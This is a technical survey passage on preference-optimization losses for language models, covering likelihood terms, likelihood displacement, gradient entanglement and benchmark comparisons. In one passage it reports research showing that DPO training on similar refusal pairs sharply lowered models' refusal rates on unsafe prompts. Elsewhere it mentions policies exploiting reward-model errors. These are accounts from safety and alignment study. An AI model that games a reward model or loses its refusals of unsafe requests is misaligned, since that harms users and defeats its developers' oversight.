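At its usual settings, most of ORPO's gradient comes from its likelihood term. RRHF and SLiC-HF also have such a term, and several researchers have added one to DPO. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) added it when training a model to solve problems with written-out reasoning. The methods differ in which response the term makes more likely.

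| Method | Response that the term raises | Weight of the term |
|---|---|---|
| RRHF | The highest-reward response in the list | 1 |
| SLiC-HF | A target, either the human-written SFT response or the best of several samples | c |
| ORPO | The chosen response of the pair | 1, against λ for the penalty |
| DPO plus NLL | The chosen response of the pair | α, averaged over tokens |

When SLiC-HF's target is neither response in the pair, the added likelihood term affects the chosen response only indirectly, through the parameters that all responses share. In the other three methods, the term directly raises the likelihood of the chosen (or best) response.

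### The gradient of DPO plus a likelihood term

Adding η times the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the DPO loss gives

L = −log σ(m) − η log π_θ(y_w | x)

where m = β(δ_θ − δ_ref) is DPO's logit. A gradient step then moves the parameters in the direction

(βσ(−m) + η) ∇log π_θ(y_w | x) − βσ(−m) ∇log π_θ(y_l | x)

The likelihood term adds η to the chosen response's coefficient and leaves the rejected response's coefficient unchanged. Pang and colleagues use α = 1 and average over tokens, so their η is 1 divided by the chosen response's length in tokens. In the running example, the chosen response has 40 tokens, so η is 0.025. With β = 0.1, the coefficients are as follows.

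| Logit m | Chosen | Rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.120 | 0.095 | 1.26 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.075 | 0.050 | 1.50 |
| 0.3 (policy) | 0.068 | 0.043 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.005 | 6.27 |
| 6 | 0.025 | 0.0002 | 102 |

On a pair that DPO ranks badly wrong, the preference part dominates, and the coefficients on the chosen and rejected responses approach β + η and β, respectively. On a pair already ranked correctly by a wide margin, the preference part fades and leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response. Such pairs have almost no influence under plain DPO, so adding the likelihood term lets them keep influencing the model late in training.

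The likelihood term also moves the optimum. In the earlier case, where 80% of annotators prefer the 40-token response, the DPO loss is lowest at a gap of −7.1, whatever the two responses' total probability. If the policy can divide its probability freely, the likelihood term alone is lowest at probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a gap of log 4, or 1.39. With η = 0.025 for both verdicts, the combined loss is lowest at a gap of about −0.2. The two terms would be lowest at the same gap only if δ_ref were −12.5 instead of −21. Otherwise any positive η pulls the policy away from DPO's KL-regularised optimum.

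Sometimes the terms do agree, and then the likelihood term selects one of DPO's many optima. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give an example with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the only training pair prefers a to b. Any policy with no probability on b and some on a minimises the DPO loss, including one that produces the worst response, c, half of the time. Adding the likelihood term leaves a single optimum, which always produces a. (Plain fine-tuning on a would also find it.)

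### Likelihood displacement

The DPO loss doesn't change with c in this example, which is one case of a more general problem. The loss depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it can fall while both of them fall. If further training took the chosen response in the running example from −48 to −58 and the rejected one from −30 to −50, the DPO loss would drop from 0.554 to 0.241, even though the chosen response would be about 22,000 times less likely. With Pang and colleagues' likelihood term, the total loss would still drop, but only from 1.754 to 1.691, so the term reduces the incentive for such a change but doesn't rule it out.

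Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They consider it benign if the lost probability goes to responses as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones. To show that it happens even in a very simple setting, they used DPO to train models on a single prompt that asks whether the model agrees with a statement and takes a one-token answer. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability, averaged over ten runs.

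| Model | Preference | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "sure" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "no" |

A language model turns the text so far into a vector, its hidden embedding, and scores each possible next token by the inner product of this vector with the token's own vector. In their explanation, a DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. When the two tokens are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may match an unrelated or opposite token better than the chosen one. Razin and colleagues prove that, in this one-token setting, the chosen token's probability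 cannot fall if the hidden embedding stays fixed.

For longer responses, they derive a similarity measure from the hidden embeddings, the CHES score. With H_w and H_l for the sums of the embeddings over the tokens of each response, it is

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖²

where the angle brackets denote an inner product. On groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a higher score went with a larger fall in the chosen responses' log-probability for every model tested. Pairs with low scores made the chosen responses more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, didn't predict the falls.

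In a safety experiment, Razin and colleagues sampled two replies to each unsafe prompt from the model itself and labelled refusals as better. For more than 70% of prompts, both replies were refusals and so were very similar to each other. DPO training then reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Adding a likelihood term prevented the drop. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores raised the refusal rate more than the likelihood term did, which suggests that the choice of pairs matters more than the extra term.

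### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, give a condition for when the two log-probabilities move together. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two log-probabilities, and a and b for the coefficients of the chosen and rejected responses. After one small step with learning rate s, the changes are approximately

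change in log π_θ(y_w | x) = s × (a‖g_w‖² − b⟨g_w, g_l⟩)

change in log π_θ(y_l | x) = s × (a⟨g_w, g_l⟩ − b‖g_l‖²)

The chosen response becomes more likely if ⟨g_w, g_l⟩ is below (a/b)‖g_w‖², and the rejected one becomes less likely if it is below (b/a)‖g_l‖². Under DPO a equals b, so for both to happen the inner product has to be smaller than both squared norms. Yuan and colleagues call the dependence of each response on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement".

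A likelihood term raises a/b, which makes it easier for the chosen response's probability to rise and harder for the rejected one's to fall. For example, if the chosen and rejected gradients have norms of 1 and 1.5 and an inner product of 1.2, the chosen response's probability rises when a/b is above 1.2, and the rejected one's falls when a/b is below 1.875. DPO, where a/b is 1, therefore lowers both. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, as it is here. With the coefficients from the earlier table, a/b stays between 1.2 and 1.875 until m reaches about 0.9.

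After that, both responses become more likely. In this example, the likelihood term raises the rejected response faster than the chosen one because the inner product is larger than ‖g_w‖². If the gradients kept the same norms and inner product, the gap would stop growing at m ≈ 2.8, where the preference term offsets this effect, whereas plain DPO would keep widening it. A term that keeps the chosen response likely can therefore also limit how well the model learns to avoid the rejected one.

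#### Which tokens cause it

Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of short texts. When the responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the chosen response became more likely. When both responses ended in the same extra words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the chosen response became less likely, and its likelihood fell further when the shared ending was longer. The gradients of the contrasting words had a negative inner product, while those of the identical words were closely aligned.

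The result for one-token responses seems to conflict with Razin and colleagues' experiments. Yuan and colleagues' theorem for this case assumes fixed hidden embeddings, and Razin and colleagues also prove that no displacement occurs under that condition. Real training changes those embeddings, so displacement can still occur with one-token responses.

#### Measured effects

On Reddit summaries, Yuan and colleagues found that DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both responses. RRHF, SLiC-HF and two other losses with explicit terms for the chosen response consistently raised that response's log-probability. SimPO, which has no such term, lowered the average log-probabilities of both responses.

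Pang and colleagues tested whether the difference affects performance. For each problem in GSM8K, a school mathematics dataset, they sampled 30 solutions from Llama-2-70B-Chat and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that didn't. The table gives accuracy after one round of training.

| Training | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% |
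| DPO | 61.8% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% |
| DPO plus NLL | 73.1% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO plus NLL | 73.1% |

DPO lowered the probability of the chosen solutions, while adding the likelihood term raised it. SFT alone raised the probability of incorrect solutions almost as much as that of correct ones. DPO with the likelihood term was much more accurate than either DPO or SFT alone, and the term still helped when training started from an SFT model. For ORPO, by contrast, moving SFT into a separate stage improved results. Three more rounds of training, each on solutions from the latest model, raised the accuracy to 81.6%.

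These chosen responses are unusually good targets because they reached a verified answer and mostly came from the model itself. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the same loss also outperformed DPO on that study's preference data.

### The likelihood term as an adversarial regulariser

Liu and colleagues arrive at DPO plus a likelihood term from a different problem, reward over-optimisation, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors on unfamiliar responses. They call their method regularized preference optimization, or RPO. (Pang and colleagues' method is "Iterative RPO", where the R stands for reasoning.)

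They judge each policy π by the reward model that is least favourable to it. This is the r that minimises

κ × (average reward of π − average reward of a baseline − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r)

Here L(r) is the Bradley–Terry loss on the preference data, κ is a constant, and the baseline is some distribution of responses. A reward model that contradicts the data has a high L(r), so the minimisation can lower the policy's reward without greatly increasing the loss only where the data leave that reward uncertain. The algorithm returns the policy for which this minimum is highest.

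To make this practical, Liu and colleagues swap the order of the maximisation and the minimisation. For a fixed r, the best policy is the reweighted reference π_r, and its average reward minus the KL penalty equals β log Z(x). As in the derivation of DPO, the reward of a baseline response y_0 is β times its log-ratio plus β log Z(x). Subtracting this reward from β log Z(x) cancels the normaliser and leaves −β log π_r(y_0 | x) plus a constant. Multiplying by κ gives an SFT loss on the baseline responses with weight η = κβ. The same substitution turns L(r) into the DPO loss.

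The accompanying theorem bounds how much true reward the resulting policy loses relative to any comparison policy that the data cover. Coverage means that a reward model close to the truth on the dataset's pairs must also be close when it compares the comparison policy with the baseline. The theorem assumes that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the true reward is between 0 and R and is one of the candidate reward models. Swapping the maximum and the minimum also requires the set of reward models to be compact and to satisfy a form of convexity. Under these assumptions, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of preference pairs.

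This supports the form of the loss more than any particular weight. The theorem sets both κ and β proportional to 1/√N, so the likelihood term's weight shrinks like 1/N, but in practice people keep it constant. The bound is also very loose because it contains the factor (1 + exp(R))². For R = 5 and 60,000 pairs it exceeds 50, although no policy can lose more than 5. The theorem also doesn't require the baseline responses to be good. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses, but the coverage condition would also allow samples from the starting model.

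The experiments used κ = 0.005. If the code follows the formula, the likelihood term adds only 1% to the chosen response's coefficient at the start of training, whatever the value of β. The chosen responses still ended with notably higher log-probabilities than under DPO, so either a small effect sustained through training is enough or the implementation scales the term differently. Two 7-billion-parameter models trained this way beat their DPO counterparts in 56% and 54% of 150 comparisons each, with a standard error of about 4 points. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores rose from 21.2% to 23.3% for the first model and from 15.4% to 15.5% for the second.

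### Chosen responses and the reference as anchors

SLiC-HF's likelihood term was meant to replace the KL penalty, but the two protect against different changes. The KL divergence averages over the policy's own responses, so it would barely change if the policy stopped producing the running example's 40-token response, which is already extremely improbable. But a likelihood term with η = 0.025 adds 0.025 to the loss for each unit drop in that response's log-probability.

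By contrast, when a policy starts to produce something new, the KL penalty reacts more than the likelihood term. If half of the policy's probability moves to a bad response to which the reference gives a log-probability of −50, the KL divergence rises to about 24, which adds a penalty of 2.4 at β = 0.1. Each chosen response's log-probability falls by only log 2, and the likelihood term rises by 0.017. DPO doesn't measure the KL divergence during training. The penalty enters only through the formula for the optimal policy, so DPO with limited data may not prevent either change.

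Raising the likelihood of chosen responses fails when those responses aren't worth copying. Training Alpaca with RRHF on dataset replies that scored below its own made it worse. In some pairs in Razin and colleagues' safety data, both replies comply with an unsafe request, and a likelihood term trains the model to produce the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues distinguish such cases from distillation, mathematics and coding, where the chosen response often comes from a stronger model or a human demonstration and should become more likely.

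If the reference model is poor, the KL penalty helps preserve its mistakes by keeping the trained model close to it. DPO can even strengthen them, as Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* with the question "11 × 12 = ?". They sampled 500 answers from a small Qwen model and trained it to prefer five correct ones to five incorrect ones, leaving out its most probable response. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but the omitted response also became more likely. If a model's most probable answer is wrong and doesn't appear in the training pairs, neither DPO nor a likelihood term on the chosen response penalises it directly.

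### Protecting the chosen response without a constant pull

DPO-Positive, a 2024 method by Pal and colleagues, adds a penalty only when the model being trained gives the chosen response a lower probability than the reference model does. In the running example the penalty would be zero, because the chosen response's log-probability has risen by 2.

*BPO* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the difference between DPO's implicit rewards, r̂_w − r̂_l, with the smaller of r̂_w and −αr̂_l. Each step then trains whichever response has made less progress. The example's implicit rewards are +0.2 and −0.1, so with α = 1 the step would only push the rejected response down. On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 46.7% with BPO, 44.9% with DPO-Positive and 41.0% with DPO. Most of BPO's lead over DPO-Positive comes from two extra correct answers on AIME, a competition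 with 30 problems.

#### Reward calibration

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, control the ratio of the two coefficients directly. With ρ for the cosine of the angle between the gradients, Yuan and colleagues' two conditions combine, for positive ρ, into

ρ × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖ ≤ a/b ≤ (1/ρ) × ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖

Within this range, which Chen and colleagues call the disentanglement band, a small step lowers the likelihood of the rejected response without lowering that of the chosen one. The band narrows as the gradients become more alike. In the earlier illustration, ρ is 0.8 and the band runs from 1.2 to 1.875.

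Chen and colleagues' method, reward calibration, aims for a ratio of chosen to rejected coefficients equal to ‖g_l‖/‖g_w‖, which is the middle of the band on a logarithmic scale and which Yuan and colleagues had already suggested. In the illustration this ratio is 1.5, so calibration multiplies DPO's chosen coefficient by √1.5 and divides the rejected one by the same amount, changing them from 0.043 each to 0.052 and 0.035. Unlike a likelihood term, calibration keeps the ratio from growing as the pair becomes satisfied. To save computation, Chen and colleagues estimate the norms from the last layer's gradients and smooth the estimates over steps.

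They tested calibration on DPO, SimPO, contrastive preference optimization (a reference-free logistic loss with a likelihood term) and several other losses. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

| Model and loss | Without calibration | With calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 24.3 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, SimPO | 36.4 | 36.4 |
| Mistral-7B, contrastive | 35.9 | 36.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | 44.8 | 45.3 |
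| Qwen2.5-7B, SimPO | 45.5 | 45.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, contrastive | 45.3 | 45.3 |

The 12-point gain in the first row comes from an abnormally weak baseline. The uncalibrated DPO model scored 22.7% on ARC, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing on a mostly four-option test, yet its GSM8K score was normal. Another uncalibrated model, trained with a different loss, had exactly the same scores on ARC and two other benchmarks. A fault in the evaluation could explain this pattern as well as a failure in training could. The other gains are half a point or less.

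The log-probabilities are better evidence for the method. On a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO often lowered the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected responses, while the contrastive loss, with its likelihood term, tended to raise both. With calibration, both losses came closer to lowering only the rejected response's log-probability. Calibration also helped DPO in conversation, where the calibrated model had a 70.6% win rate against the baseline on AlpacaEval prompts.

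#### Penalising the reference model's greedy response

Sun (2026), in *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization*, adds a third response to each pair. This is the reference model's greedy response y_g, which it produces by taking the most probable token at every step. The loss is

L_DPO + λ × max(0, −δ_θ) × P(y_g)

where P(y_g) is a penalty that grows with the average log-probability of y_g under the policy. It applies only while the policy gives the rejected response a higher total probability than the chosen one, and training treats the factor max(0, −δ_θ) as a constant. Sun calls the method DPOP, a name that Pal and colleagues also use for DPO-Positive.

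The penalty can be far larger than the DPO loss. In the running example, δ_θ is −18, so the factor is 18. With Sun's settings for Llama-3-8B and a greedy response that averages −0.3 per token, P(y_g) is 2.2 and the penalty is about 40, compared with a DPO loss of 0.554. The factor uses summed log-probabilities, so the penalty applies mostly to pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates are as follows.

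| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | α-DPO | DPO with greedy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.8% | 44.0% | 41.5% | 46.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.9% | 73.1% | 74.9% | 78.2% |

Sun selected the settings by their scores on this same benchmark, which favours the new method. With Llama, the fifth-best setting scored 43.5%, slightly below SimPO. The type of penalty also mattered. One that penalises each token of the greedy response separately scored 41.4%, no better than DPO alone.

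Sun doesn't report what happened to the chosen responses' log-probabilities, so the higher win rates don't show that the penalty prevents displacement. The penalty could make displacement worse when the greedy response is good. If the chosen response closely resembles the greedy one, their gradients will have a large inner product, and a step that makes the greedy response less likely will tend to lower the chosen response's probability too.

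## Controlled comparisons of the trained models

Researchers who propose a new loss may tune it more carefully than the older losses they compare it with. Gorbatovski and colleagues had no new method to promote. They trained models with eight existing losses, using the same starting models and data for each and searching over a similar range of settings.

For chat, they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on the 207,865 conversations in UltraChat, then trained them for one epoch on 61,135 UltraFeedback pairs. They also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen2.5 7B and 14B to solve mathematics problems. In most cases they tried at least six values of β with three or four learning rates and reported the best result. Their main chat benchmarks were AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model judges the answers.

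### ORPO with and without its likelihood term

ORPO normally trains a base model in one stage. To test whether a separate SFT stage helps, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using the chosen responses for SFT and the pairs for preference training. In the table, "full loss" means the likelihood term plus the penalty.

| Starting model and loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
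|---|---|---|
| Base, SFT only | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| Base, full ORPO loss | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Base, full ASFT loss | 14.5% | 7.5% |
| SFT model, full ORPO loss | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT model, full ASFT loss | 11.4% | 7.5% |
| SFT model, ORPO penalty only | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT model, ASFT penalty only | 16.4% | 10.6% |
| SFT model, DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

With the full loss, ORPO scored slightly lower when trained from the SFT model than from the base model, though the difference is within the margin of error. Dropping the likelihood term after SFT, which left only the penalty, raised the score from 13.4% to 24.1%, about the same as DPO.

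The running example suggests why. With λ = 1, the full ORPO loss pushes the chosen response up about three times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down (1.57 against 0.51). The penalty alone pushes about equally hard in both directions (0.57 against 0.51). If a model has already been through SFT on the same chosen responses, most of the full loss's gradient repeats that training, which on its own reached only 6.7%.

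The effect may be smaller than it appears in the table. After SFT, the full loss did best with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the highest that Gorbatovski and colleagues tried in that setting. The best one-stage run also used the highest learning rate and the largest λ in its grid, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap.

Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT term to SimPO's loss also lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score. But in Pang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding an SFT term to DPO's loss helped even when the model had already been through SFT.

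### Eight losses after tuning

Four of the eight losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO's penalty) are pairwise, meaning that they depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four are pointwise, meaning that they score each response separately, although Cal-DPO also contains a DPO-type term. Apart from ASFT's penalty, the pointwise losses use DPO's log-ratios, r_w and r_l. APO-Zero minimises σ(βr_l) − σ(βr_w), NCA (noise contrastive alignment) uses separate logistic terms, and Cal-DPO uses squared penalties to pull r_w towards 1/(2β) and r_l towards −1/(2β).

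The table gives the best result for each loss. The summary column shows the win rate against reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. The mathematics columns show the average success rate over six benchmarks, which need no judge.

| Loss | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B | Maths, 7B | Maths, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 91.2% | 11.4% | 26.8% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
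| IPO | 91.4% | 11.2% | 28.2% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 91.6% | 10.6% | 27.7% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO penalty | 90.2% | 10.7% | 28.3% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | 92.6% | 10.4% | 23.2% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | 91.8% | 10.3% | 23.2% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | 91.4% | 10.6% | 23.2% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT penalty | 87.2% | 10.6% | 20.8% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

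On summaries, seven of the eight losses are within 2.4 points of one another. With 500 test posts, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so only ASFT clearly differs from the rest. The 3B chat models are also nearly tied on AlpacaEval 2. At 8B, every pairwise loss beats every pointwise one on both chat benchmarks, and Mistral 7B shows the same split. The four pairwise losses are much closer together, and their order changes from column to column.

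#### The effect of tuning β

Tuning β instead of leaving it at 1 raised the ORPO penalty's score by 3.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with the 8B model and by 7.0 points on summaries. Without that gain, ORPO would have been about two points behind DPO on AlpacaEval 2 instead of slightly ahead. ASFT gained 8.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 43.4 on summaries, so at β = 1 it would have won only about 44% of the summary comparisons.

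The best β for DPO at 8B was 0.003, far below the usual 0.1. At that value, the running example has a gradient weight of 0.498, and setting its reference gap of −21 to zero raises the weight only to 0.513. At β = 0.1, the same change doubles the weight. A very small β thus removes most of the reference model's influence on the gradient, which may be one reason DPO and the reference-free losses ended up so close.

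The reference model still seemed to make training more stable. Across the grid of learning rates and β values, losses that used one were less likely to produce a poor model, though their best scores were no higher. Of the eight losses, ORPO was the most sensitive to hyperparameters on AlpacaEval 2 with 8B models. Its best setting scored 28.3%, but the next two averaged 24.4%.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also compared AlpacaEval 2 scores with the KL divergence from a reference model. At 8B parameters, the pairwise losses reached higher scores, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The KL divergence for ORPO and ASFT did not stay near zero even at high β, because neither penalty includes the reference model.

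#### How strong is the pairwise advantage?

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked the split with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four. At 8B, the actual division gave the pairwise group the largest advantage of any division on all four chat metrics, so p = 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest value this test can give. At 3B, p was 0.014 on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate, 0.057 on AlpacaEval 2's length-controlled win rate, and 0.443 on MT-Bench.

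The four results at 8B are not independent, because all the metrics score the same trained models. The test also treats the losses as interchangeable, although several are closely related. Still, unequal tuning can't easily explain the gap. At 8B, each pointwise loss had at least 24 combinations of β and learning rate, compared with 18 for DPO and seven for SimPO. The gap also remains when each loss is scored by the average of its three best settings, which ranges from 25.7% to 27.1% for the pairwise losses and from 20.3% to 22.8% for the pointwise ones.

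A cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. Comparing ORPO with ASFT is one such test, since both use log-odds. Gorbatovski and colleagues added two more on mathematics. One uses the score from *AlphaPO* (2025), which reshapes SimPO's length-normalised probability, and the other uses a forward-KL score, −β × π_ref(y | x)/π_θ(y | x).

| Score | Pairwise, 7B | Pointwise, 7B | Pairwise, 14B | Pointwise, 14B |
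|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise version is better in all six comparisons, by less than a point at 7B and by one to two points at 14B. But the choice of score can matter more, since the pairwise forward-KL loss is about four points behind DPO at both sizes and also behind all four original pointwise losses. Gorbatovski and colleagues' conclusion that the score is secondary therefore holds for log-ratios and log-odds, but not for every score.

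Extreme values of β also worked best in the mathematics runs. At 7B, ORPO did best at β = 0.001, where every pair has nearly the same weight, while SimPO did best at β = 20, where the logistic link is close to a hinge. Their results differed by less than a point, so the shape of the link seems to have mattered little on this task.

### The prompt-bias hypothesis

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on the average score for each prompt. A pointwise loss penalises a model for giving high scores to all the responses to one prompt and low scores to all the responses to another, even though this doesn't affect how the model ranks the responses to either prompt.

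To measure the effect, add the same small amount ε to both scores in a pair. A pairwise loss doesn't change, because the difference between the scores stays the same. For ASFT's penalty, whose scores are log-odds, the loss changes by about

ε × (P_w + P_l − 1)

In the running example, the bracket is 0.301 + 0.223 − 1 = −0.476, so raising both log-odds lowers the loss. ASFT therefore trains the model to change the average score as well as the gap.

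According to the hypothesis, this matters mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. On easy tasks, the model has enough capacity both to correct the average scores and to rank the responses. On very hard tasks, it has too little capacity to make much progress with either kind of loss. On tasks in between, correcting the averages leaves less capacity for ranking difficult pairs. This would fit the near ties on summaries and 3B chat and the clear difference at 8B.

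#### Tests with small networks

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on artificial data. Each prompt was a number between 0 and 1, with two responses of different quality. For half of the prompts, they added 0.9 to both quality values, which created a bias without changing which response was better. They then trained networks with one hidden layer of one to eight units on 1,600 examples, tested them on another 400, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times.

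All the losses gave the same accuracy without the added bias. With the bias, the pointwise losses reduced the differences between prompts' average scores, as predicted. Accuracy was similar for all the losses when the model had one hidden unit. The pairwise losses were more accurate with three hidden units, and accuracy was similar again with more than four.

The result with one hidden unit only weakly supports the hypothesis, because one unit is enough for the task. The network receives each response's quality value as an input, and any function that increases with this value ranks every pair correctly. One hidden unit can represent such a function, so low accuracy here could come from difficulties in training but not from a lack of capacity for ranking.

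#### Evidence from the language models

In the 8B chat models, average scores varied more between prompts after pairwise training than after pointwise training, relative to the total variation in scores. At 3B, the results were mixed on both chat and summaries. This is consistent with pointwise losses removing prompt bias, but doesn't show that removing it made the models worse. Gorbatovski and colleagues leave open whether removing the bias is useful.

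Another difficulty is that, at the tuned settings, the pushes on the chosen and rejected responses almost cancel in their effect on the average score. At 8B, the best β was 0.0003 for NCA and Cal-DPO and 0.003 for APO-Zero. With the running example's log-ratios of +2 and −1, Cal-DPO pushes the chosen response's score up with a strength of 3,329 and the rejected one's down with a strength of 3,331. For all three losses, the net push is less than 0.1% of the push on either response. Even if the log-ratios fell to −100 and −200, the net push would be at most about a fifth of the push on either response.

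So at these settings, three of the four pointwise losses behave much like pairwise ones for a large part of training. A small imbalance may still matter, since the two responses' gradients often overlap and its effect can build up over many steps. ASFT fits the hypothesis better, because at its best β of 0.1, its net push in the example is about a tenth of the individual pushes, and it had the lowest chat scores at 8B. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why the other three also did clearly worse than DPO.

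### Why ORPO ranks lower elsewhere

Yang and colleagues tested their constrained preference optimization (CPO) against nine other losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. ORPO ranked near the bottom.

| Loss | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 13.5% | 19.2% |
| SLiC-HF | 15.1% | 22.9% |
| Contrastive preference optimization | 16.0% | 26.6% |
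| RRHF | 16.4% | 20.5% |
| ORPO | 17.3% | 21.7% |
| KTO | 17.4% | 23.1% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 26.9% |
| DPO | 25.1% | 28.9% |
| SimPO | 25.9% | 30.0% |
| CPO | 26.6% | 32.6% |

In describing the experiments, they don't state whether they retrained the older methods, how they tuned them, or which version of ORPO they used. The SLiC-HF figures, at least, don't come from the SimPO paper's results on the same training data, where Meng and colleagues report 33.9% for SLiC-HF, more than twice the figure in the table.

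Part of the discrepancy must come from the evaluation. Wu and colleagues report 24.0% for the starting model before any preference training, compared with 13.5% here. If both rows refer to the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the difference can't come from training, but it could come from the judge, the prompt format or the way the model generated its answers.

CPO's own score also varied, rising from 26.6% to 34.0% when Yang and colleagues switched the judge to GPT-4.1 because the original had been withdrawn. But the average answer length also fell from 1,879 to 1,702, which a new judge can't cause, so the two scores must come from different sets of answers.

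The scores in Yang and colleagues' table are lower, but their order resembles the one Wu and colleagues found on the same model and data. The next table gives Wu and colleagues' length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 results for four set-ups. Wu and colleagues report tuning the baselines thoroughly, but their SLiC-HF scores for the third set-up are identical to Meng and colleagues', so they probably copied that row.

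| Loss | Llama-3-8B, weaker reward model | Mistral-7B, weaker reward model | Llama-3-8B, stronger reward model | Gemma-2-9B, stronger reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 19.0% | 24.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 24.1% | 33.9% | 65.1% |
| ORPO | 31.6% | 24.0% | 36.5% | 56.2% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 20.3% | 48.2% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 30.2% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 30.4% | 57.7% | 73.6% |

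ORPO is well behind DPO in three of the four columns but ahead of it on Mistral. The ranking therefore depends on the model and data, even when one group runs the comparison.

The likelihood term is the most plausible reason for ORPO's low rank. SLiC-HF, contrastive preference optimization, RRHF and ORPO all include one in their standard forms, and they are the four lowest-scoring trained models on AlpacaEval 2 in Yang and colleagues' table. In Gorbatovski and colleagues' experiments, keeping the term after SFT lowered ORPO's score by almost 11 points, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct has already been through SFT. KTO doesn't fit this explanation, because it scored only 17.4% without such a term. It learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, which makes it closer to the pointwise losses.

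The other differences favour the same result. Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned β for ORPO's penalty, which the standard version fixes at 1. Their high-ranking ORPO model therefore differs from standard ORPO in training stages, likelihood term and β, and is essentially a reference-free DPO with a different score. Yang and colleagues' table provides evidence about some complete version of ORPO applied to an instruction-tuned model, but little about the penalty itself.

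Neither study isolates the effect of using odds. That would require comparing ORPO's penalty with a logistic loss on average log-probabilities that has no offset, using the same starting model and tuning β separately for each. SimPO comes closest to that loss, but Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a required gap of 0.5 for the 8B model. SimPO scored 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and ORPO scored 28.3%, so there is no sign that odds make much difference.

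### Judges, answer length and model size

SimPO's advantage over DPO comes largely from the correction for length. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the stronger reward model, *AlphaPO* reports that SimPO leads by 4.5 points in length-controlled win rate but only 0.9 in raw win rate. Wu and colleagues report leads of 7.4 and 2.1 points, and Yang and colleagues report that SimPO leads by 0.8 with the correction and trails by 1.1 without it. Meng and colleagues likewise attribute much of SimPO's advantage on this benchmark to shorter answers.

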